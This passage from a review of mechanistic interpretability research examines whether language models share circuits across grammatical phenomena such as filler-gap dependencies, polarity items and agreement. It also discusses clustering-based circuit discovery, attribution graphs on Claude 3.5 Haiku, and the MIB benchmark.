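That would be the best evidence so far of a component for grammar as a whole, but the test is too loose to show that such a component exists. Strengthening a few middle-layer heads might help with many kinds of sentence for reasons unrelated to their structure. Comparing them with other heads from the same layers would help rule this out. In Gemma 3 1B, strengthening the corresponding heads by a factor of 1.5 also raised accuracy on HANS, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another,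 but only from 52.3 to 54.9 per cent.

### Polarity items do not fit one pattern

Kumon and Yanaka repeated the experiment with eight contexts that allow the negative polarity items "any" and "ever". The contexts included "No student has liked any", "The host will sleep if the guest eats any", "Has the actor sold any" and "This is the fastest kid that had liked any". Each had a counterpart that does not allow the word, such as "The student has liked".

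They had to adjust the score slightly for polarity items. In a filler-gap pair, each of the two possible next words is right in one sentence and wrong in the other, but "some" is often acceptable whether or not "any" is. They therefore measured how patching changed the probability of "any" or "ever" alone.

No common mechanism appeared across the licensing contexts. With "no", information reached the last word through earlier layers than in other contexts. Conditionals ("if") and superlatives ("fastest") depended most on different heads and MLPs. The researchers think this is because licensing depends on both structure and meaning, in proportions that vary by context.

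According to an influential theory from 1979, polarity items occur in contexts where a statement about a general category implies the same statement about a narrower one. "No dogs barked" implies "No poodles barked", so "no" licenses "any", while "Some dogs barked" does not imply "Some poodles barked". In 2021, researchers who probed a small network of an older design reported that it treated these contexts uniformly, as the theory would predict. Kumon and Yanaka, however, found no uniform mechanism in the transformers they patched.

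Later linguists had already argued that polarity items fall into several classes with different requirements, partly because questions license "any" but do not fit the 1979 theory. A model may therefore lack a single mechanism because the category is less unified than it first seemed. Some of the contrast between the two phenomena may also come from the test sentences. The eight polarity contexts differ in where the licensing word is and in what follows it, whereas the filler-gap sentences mostly share one template.

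### Formal and functional competence

Hanna and colleagues tested formal linguistic competence, a larger grouping than either filler-gap dependencies or agreement. Formal competence is the ability to get the form of language right, including word endings, syntax and word categories. Functional competence is the ability to achieve something with language, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, or keeping track of a situation. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues proposed the distinction for language models in 2024, based on evidence that certain regions of the human brain respond to language but not to mathematics or music. Some neuroscientists dispute this account.

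If models have a similar division, circuits for formal tasks should resemble one another and differ from circuits for functional tasks. The researchers chose five tasks of each kind:

| Formal | Functional |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | IOI |
| Gendered pronouns ("Maria said that", "she") | Colored Objects |
| Negative polarity items | Entity tracking (which object is in which box) |
| Hypernymy ("Roses are a type of", "flower") | Greater-than |
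| Plurals of invented words ("one trult", "two trults") | Capital cities |

IOI and greater-than are both on the functional side, so by this classification the two best-known circuits say little about grammar.

The study used five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers found the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, then compared every pair of circuits in two ways:

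| Pair of tasks | Median edge overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which task supplies the circuit |

Formal circuits share few edges with one another, hardly more than they share with functional circuits. They do better on one another's tasks than on functional tasks, but still poorly, scoring 0.11 compared with the 0.85 that each circuit reaches on its own task. The stronger evidence for a formal group is that when the tasks were sorted by which circuits can perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster, separate from the functional ones.

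The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size. The agreement circuit has 0.71 per cent of the model's edges on average, and the Colored Objects circuit has 3.00 per cent. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.71 / 3.00, or about 0.24, but this limit does not apply to cross-task faithfulness.

All ten circuits also have a common core. Every circuit contains every MLP, and most of the edges they all share connect one MLP to another, throughout the depth of the model. Removing the shared edges shrank the circuits by half or more but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. The core serves functional tasks as much as formal ones, so it is not specific to grammar.

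The functional tasks come as sentences, but this does not explain much of the overlap between functional and formal circuits. The researchers added two tasks without sentences, arithmetic in symbols and the repetition of random tokens, and these overlapped with the formal tasks by 0.09 on average.

### Units, heads and edges

The four studies compared different parts and also counted different things as evidence of sharing:

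| Study | Parts compared | Evidence of sharing | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Single units | The same units respond to errors | Kinds of agreement share units |
| Boguraev and colleagues | One direction | A direction also works on a new construction | Filler-gap constructions share a direction |
| Kumon and Yanaka | Heads and MLPs | Patching has similar effects | Filler-gap constructions share heads, polarity contexts do not |
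| Hanna and colleagues | Edges, then components and neurons | Overlap and cross-task faithfulness | Formal tasks share few edges but can partly do one another's work |

The best evidence on whether the size of the parts matters comes from Hanna and colleagues, who repeated their comparison with whole components and with single neurons, in the same models and on the same tasks. In their study, size mattered less than the choice of measure. The circuits changed a great deal, and those made of components took up about a quarter of the model. But at all three sizes, cross-task faithfulness revealed a formal group and overlap did not. The group was clearest for components and neurons.

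The size of the parts studied explains more of the difference between the results for units and directions. Li and Kim found a single direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences across many phenomena, while the unit study found no unit that serves all of them. Both findings can be true if each unit responds only weakly to errors. Suppose a grammatical error shifts each of 100 units by only a tenth of its normal variation, so that none of them stands out. If the units vary independently, their sum gives a signal 10 times as clear as any one unit's, because the total shift is 100 times as large and the variation only 10 times as large. A direction can capture that sum, but a list of the top 1 per cent of units may miss it.

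Comparing heads can also lead to a different conclusion than comparing units. One head writes a vector, so it could carry "who" in one construction and "the boy" in another while affecting mostly different units. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of attention and MLPs separately, they found the units for agreement mainly in MLPs and those for filler-gap dependencies, binding and polarity items mainly in attention. Studying only heads could therefore miss much of what different kinds of agreement share.

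The studies also examined different points in a sentence. The unit study read activations at the end, after any error had occurred, while the patching studies looked for what determines the next word, before an error is possible. A model might detect many kinds of agreement error in the same way and still use separate parts to produce the right form.

These differences may explain why filler-gap dependencies did not stand out in the unit study, although two other groups found shared structure in them. The sentences also differed, because the gap's position varies in BLiMP's filler-gap sets, while the other two groups kept the gap after the verb and varied the construction around it.

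The remaining claims are largely compatible. Kryvosheieva and colleagues cite the work on filler-gap directions for comparison when arguing against generic units for syntax. But that work does not support generic syntax either, because the filler-gap direction had much less effect on subject–verb agreement, one of its controls. The low overlap between formal circuits is also consistent with shared filler-gap heads, because the formal tasks are as different as choosing a verb form and naming the category of a rose. Within a single model, Pythia 1B, the agreement circuit mainly uses head 13.7, while filler-gap constructions use heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2.

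A circuit study could therefore reasonably target filler-gap dependencies, and perhaps agreement, though no causal test has yet shown that the different kinds of agreement depend on the same units. "General grammatical knowledge" is a much weaker candidate. The main reason to keep looking for machinery shared across constructions is that strengthening the three filler-gap heads improved agreement only where another noun comes between the subject and the verb. Choosing the right noun in such sentences is the step the agreement circuit leaves unexplained. Ablating the three heads and measuring whether head 13.7 then reads from the wrong noun would test whether they perform this step.

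## Choosing what to study without picking tasks by hand

Circuit researchers and BERTologists disagree about how broad a target should be, but in both fields someone decides in advance what to look for. Wang and colleagues wrote the IOI templates, and linguists wrote the grammars behind BLiMP. This approach can miss behaviours that nobody thought of, and it is open to Casper's complaint that researchers pick the tasks with neat circuits. Some researchers have therefore tried to avoid choosing tasks themselves. They let an algorithm find behaviours in ordinary text, trace any single prompt they are given, or test their methods on a fixed set of tasks.

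### Behaviours found by clustering text

The paper in which Marks and colleagues examined agreement also describes a pipeline that produces thousands of circuits from raw text. The pipeline groups passages that the model seems to process in the same way, using a method that Eric Michaud and colleagues published in 2023, then finds a circuit for each group.

The passages come from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The researchers kept only the places where Pythia-70M gave the right next token a probability above 90 per cent in some experiments and 74 per cent in others. They also left out cases where the last token of the passage and the right answer had already appeared side by side, because a model can get these right by copying the earlier text.

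They then described each passage by a list of numbers from inside the model. They tried several kinds, including activations, the activations' estimated effects on the answer, and gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the prediction. For most of these, they compared passages by the angle between their lists:

similarity = 1 − angle / 180°

Two lists score 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers used a standard algorithm to cluster 8,192 passages by these similarities. For the gradients, they used an algorithm that needed less computation and could handle 100,000 passages.

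Finding circuits for the clusters required a change of method. For agreement, the researchers had pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects, but ordinary text has no such counterpart to patch from. They therefore estimated what would happen if they set each feature to zero:

effect = log P(next token, feature unchanged) − log P(next token, feature set to zero)

If zeroing a feature cut the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.45, its effect would be ln 2, or about 0.69. The fifth word of one passage has no particular relation to the fifth word of another, so the researchers summed each feature's effects over all positions in a passage, then averaged the totals over the cluster. The resulting circuit shows which features matter but not where in the text they act.

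One cluster contains sequences that count upwards, such as "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2", "Chapter 3", "Chapter". Its circuit has general features that increment many numbers and letters, and narrow features that respond when the text before a particular number, such as 3, recurs. The two kinds combine to predict "4". In another cluster, the next word is "to". One mechanism detects words that "to" can directly follow, as in "They were excited to", and another detects an object that can come before "to", as in "They asked us to".

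Each cluster looked like a single behaviour until the researchers examined its circuit. The clustering was meant to group passages by mechanism, so it partly failed in both cases, though the failures were useful. Rai and colleagues later showed that a faithful circuit can merge two mechanisms without any sign of it in the score. Here the features were readable enough for people to notice that two mechanisms had been merged.

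### How well the clusters hold up

Marks and colleagues call evaluating their clusters and circuits "an important open problem" and acknowledge that much of their evidence is qualitative. Encouragingly, the pipeline found features for counting and repetition, which other researchers had already studied with hand-made data.

The paper's quantitative tests mostly concern targets that people chose. Raters gave features from an agreement circuit an average of 62 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 53 for random features and about 30 for neurons. (The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have scored them differently.)

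In a more practical test, the researchers used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9 per cent of the time and their gender 87.4 per cent. The researchers read the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 per cent, and the match with gender fell to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. This is good evidence that people can understand and use feature circuits, but the researchers report no comparable test for the clusters.

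The pipeline covers far more behaviours than anyone would list by hand, but the choice of filter still affects what gets studied. Most places in a text allow several next words, and the filter discards nearly all of these places. GPT-2 small assigns the right name in IOI an average probability of 49 per cent, which would fail either cut-off. Many agreement prompts would probably fail too, since a model can divide its probability among "are", "were" and "have" after a plural subject. The clusters are therefore a poor measure of how common such behaviours are.

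The method also takes a lot of compute for larger models. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, a forum post, notes that Marks and colleagues extended it to a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. But the method needs three sparse autoencoders for every layer, which together usually have more parameters than the model itself.

### Tracing one prompt

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic instead studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, one prompt at a time. For a chosen token in the model's response, they produced an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to that token and their effects on one another.

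Claude's neurons are too hard to interpret, so the graph instead traces a "replacement model", a technique that the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduces. The researchers trained a separate network to imitate Claude's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt they add "error nodes" that make up the difference. They copy the attention patterns from Claude unchanged. Finally, they remove the parts of the graph that contribute little and manually group features with related meanings.

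Their first example is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin" that skips Texas.

The researchers then tested this account on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and Claude named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". These experiments are more convincing than the graph alone because they show that the intermediate step affects Claude's answer.

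### What one graph can show

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The published examples come from these successes, and the researchers believe that even there they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is not a success rate for ordinary use, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying.

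"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" warns against generalizing from its examples, which it calls "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. The researchers suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they "cannot guarantee it". For example, in one rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before Claude began the line that ends with that word, which suggests planning, but the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated. Claude may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack features for some of the planned words.

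A more basic limitation for grammar is that the graphs take attention as given and do not explain it. For an IOI prompt, such a graph would not explain why the name-mover heads attend to "Mary", which much of the IOI circuit serves to explain, or why an agreement head reads from "key" instead of "cabinets".

Two papers from 2026 trace single prompts without a replacement model. *Query Circuits* follows the flow of information inside the original model, and argues that this gives more faithful explanations with less computation. It also argues that a circuit for a general capability such as IOI doesn't explain why a model gives a particular answer to a particular question. Franco and colleagues' method explains attention and needs only one run of the model per prompt. Their results show that GPT-2 small has two kinds of IOI circuit, so a researcher who traced only one prompt would have found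 one kind and had no reason to suspect the other.

One remedy is to trace many prompts, but someone then has to interpret all the graphs. *ADAG* (2026) automates this step by grouping the features and describing each group. On a whole dataset of questions about capitals, it sorted the features into 64 groups. The paper also reports that researchers had found very similar two-step circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which extends the Dallas result to another model but not to other kinds of reasoning.

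### A fixed set of tasks

*MIB*, the 2025 benchmark by Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, provides a standard set of tasks for researchers to share. It scores interpretability methods, so any general conclusions it supports are about those methods, not about what models know.

Two of the benchmark's four main tasks, IOI and two-digit arithmetic, had already been studied extensively. The designers chose the other two because they had not been studied. One consists of multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt. The other is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions in easy and hard versions. According to a footnote, reusing the old tasks "can lead to hill-climbing on narrow distributions", meaning that methods might keep improving on IOI without getting better at anything else. For the same reason, the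 private test set for IOI uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

The designers tested four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. GPT-2 small answers 92 per cent of the IOI prompts correctly but no more than 9 per cent on any other task. Circuit researchers therefore cannot use GPT-2 small, the model they know best, to check their methods on the new tasks.

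The first part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. The scores below, all for Llama, are distances from perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. All three methods use gradients to estimate each edge's effect. The first uses a single gradient. The other two average several gradients taken at steps between the two prompts, one between their inputs and the other between their activations.

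| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Colour questions | Easy science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Average between inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Average between activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Averaging between inputs performed best across the whole benchmark, but the table also supports the worry in the footnote. On the two familiar tasks, the methods all get nearly perfect, nearly identical scores. On the science questions, averaging between activations does much worse than the simple method it was meant to improve on, and nobody could have predicted this from the IOI scores.

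The novelty of the tasks is probably not the whole explanation. In Gemma, the same three methods scored between 0.02 and 0.05 on IOI, the colour questions and the easy science questions. The way Llama answers these questions may make its circuits harder to find.

In the second part of the benchmark, researchers propose the steps of an algorithm, and a method has to find where the model represents each step. It also includes a task about the country, continent and language of cities. Distributed alignment search, the method used to study filler-gap dependencies, did best overall. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's vectors. When the methods were used to find where Gemma represents the position of the right answer in colour questions, average accuracy across layers was 79 per cent with alignment search, 56 per cent with ordinary dimensions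 and 48 per cent with autoencoder features.

This challenges the clustering pipeline, which depends on such features, but not decisively, because the benchmark tests whether features match steps people have already thought of, and Marks and colleagues wanted to find mechanisms nobody had anticipated. Human guesses can also be wrong. No method did well at finding the step of carrying a one in addition, and the results for Gemma were no better than chance.

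### Selection and competence

MIB acknowledges that "any set of models or tasks will be incomplete". Its four tasks are less varied than their names suggest, because the two previously unstudied ones both consist of multiple-choice questions with four options. None of the four tests grammar, unless one counts IOI, which Hanna and colleagues class as functional. The new tasks will also become familiar as researchers compete on the public leaderboard.

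Work from 2026 suggests that researchers have been slow to change which tasks they study. Rai and colleagues used four tasks that are common in earlier circuit research, Franco and colleagues used IOI, and *ADAG* used the capitals question because its circuit was already well understood. Known circuits are useful for checking new methods, but much of the evidence for methods designed to free researchers from familiar tasks still comes from those tasks.

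Clustering and benchmarks at least make selection easier to inspect. Marks and colleagues put all their clusters on a public website, so anyone could draw a random sample and count how many have circuits that people can understand. This count would begin to answer Casper's complaint about cherry-picking, which the IOI and greater-than studies could not answer. The two circuits that the paper annotates in full do not provide such a count.

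A more serious objection is that even thousands of circuits would not explain competence. A grammatical rule applies to sentences that nobody has yet written, whereas a circuit for a cluster describes the passages in that cluster. To explain the rule, researchers would have to know which circuits implement it and how they work together. Mondorf and colleagues point out in *Circuit Compositions* that most studies find circuits for individual tasks without examining how those circuits relate.

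Feature circuits make such comparisons possible. The agreement circuits for prepositional phrases and relative clauses, for example, share over 85 per cent of their features. But Marks and colleagues knew to compare those two because linguists had already grouped them under one rule. Finding such groups among thousands of unlabelled clusters would be much harder, and the evidence from individual prompts is discouraging, since Li and Subramani's neuron circuits shared few neurons across prompts for the same task.

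*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) addresses a small part of this problem. Its method samples many continuations of a text from a model and clusters them by both their meaning and the internal features that produced them, without a specified target answer. This reveals groups that clustering by meaning or mechanism alone would miss, and can separate continuations that mean much the same but arise in different ways. Steering experiments suggest that these internal differences affect what the model writes. A theory of grammar would also require finding a common mechanism behind sentences that look different and predicting which new sentences use it.
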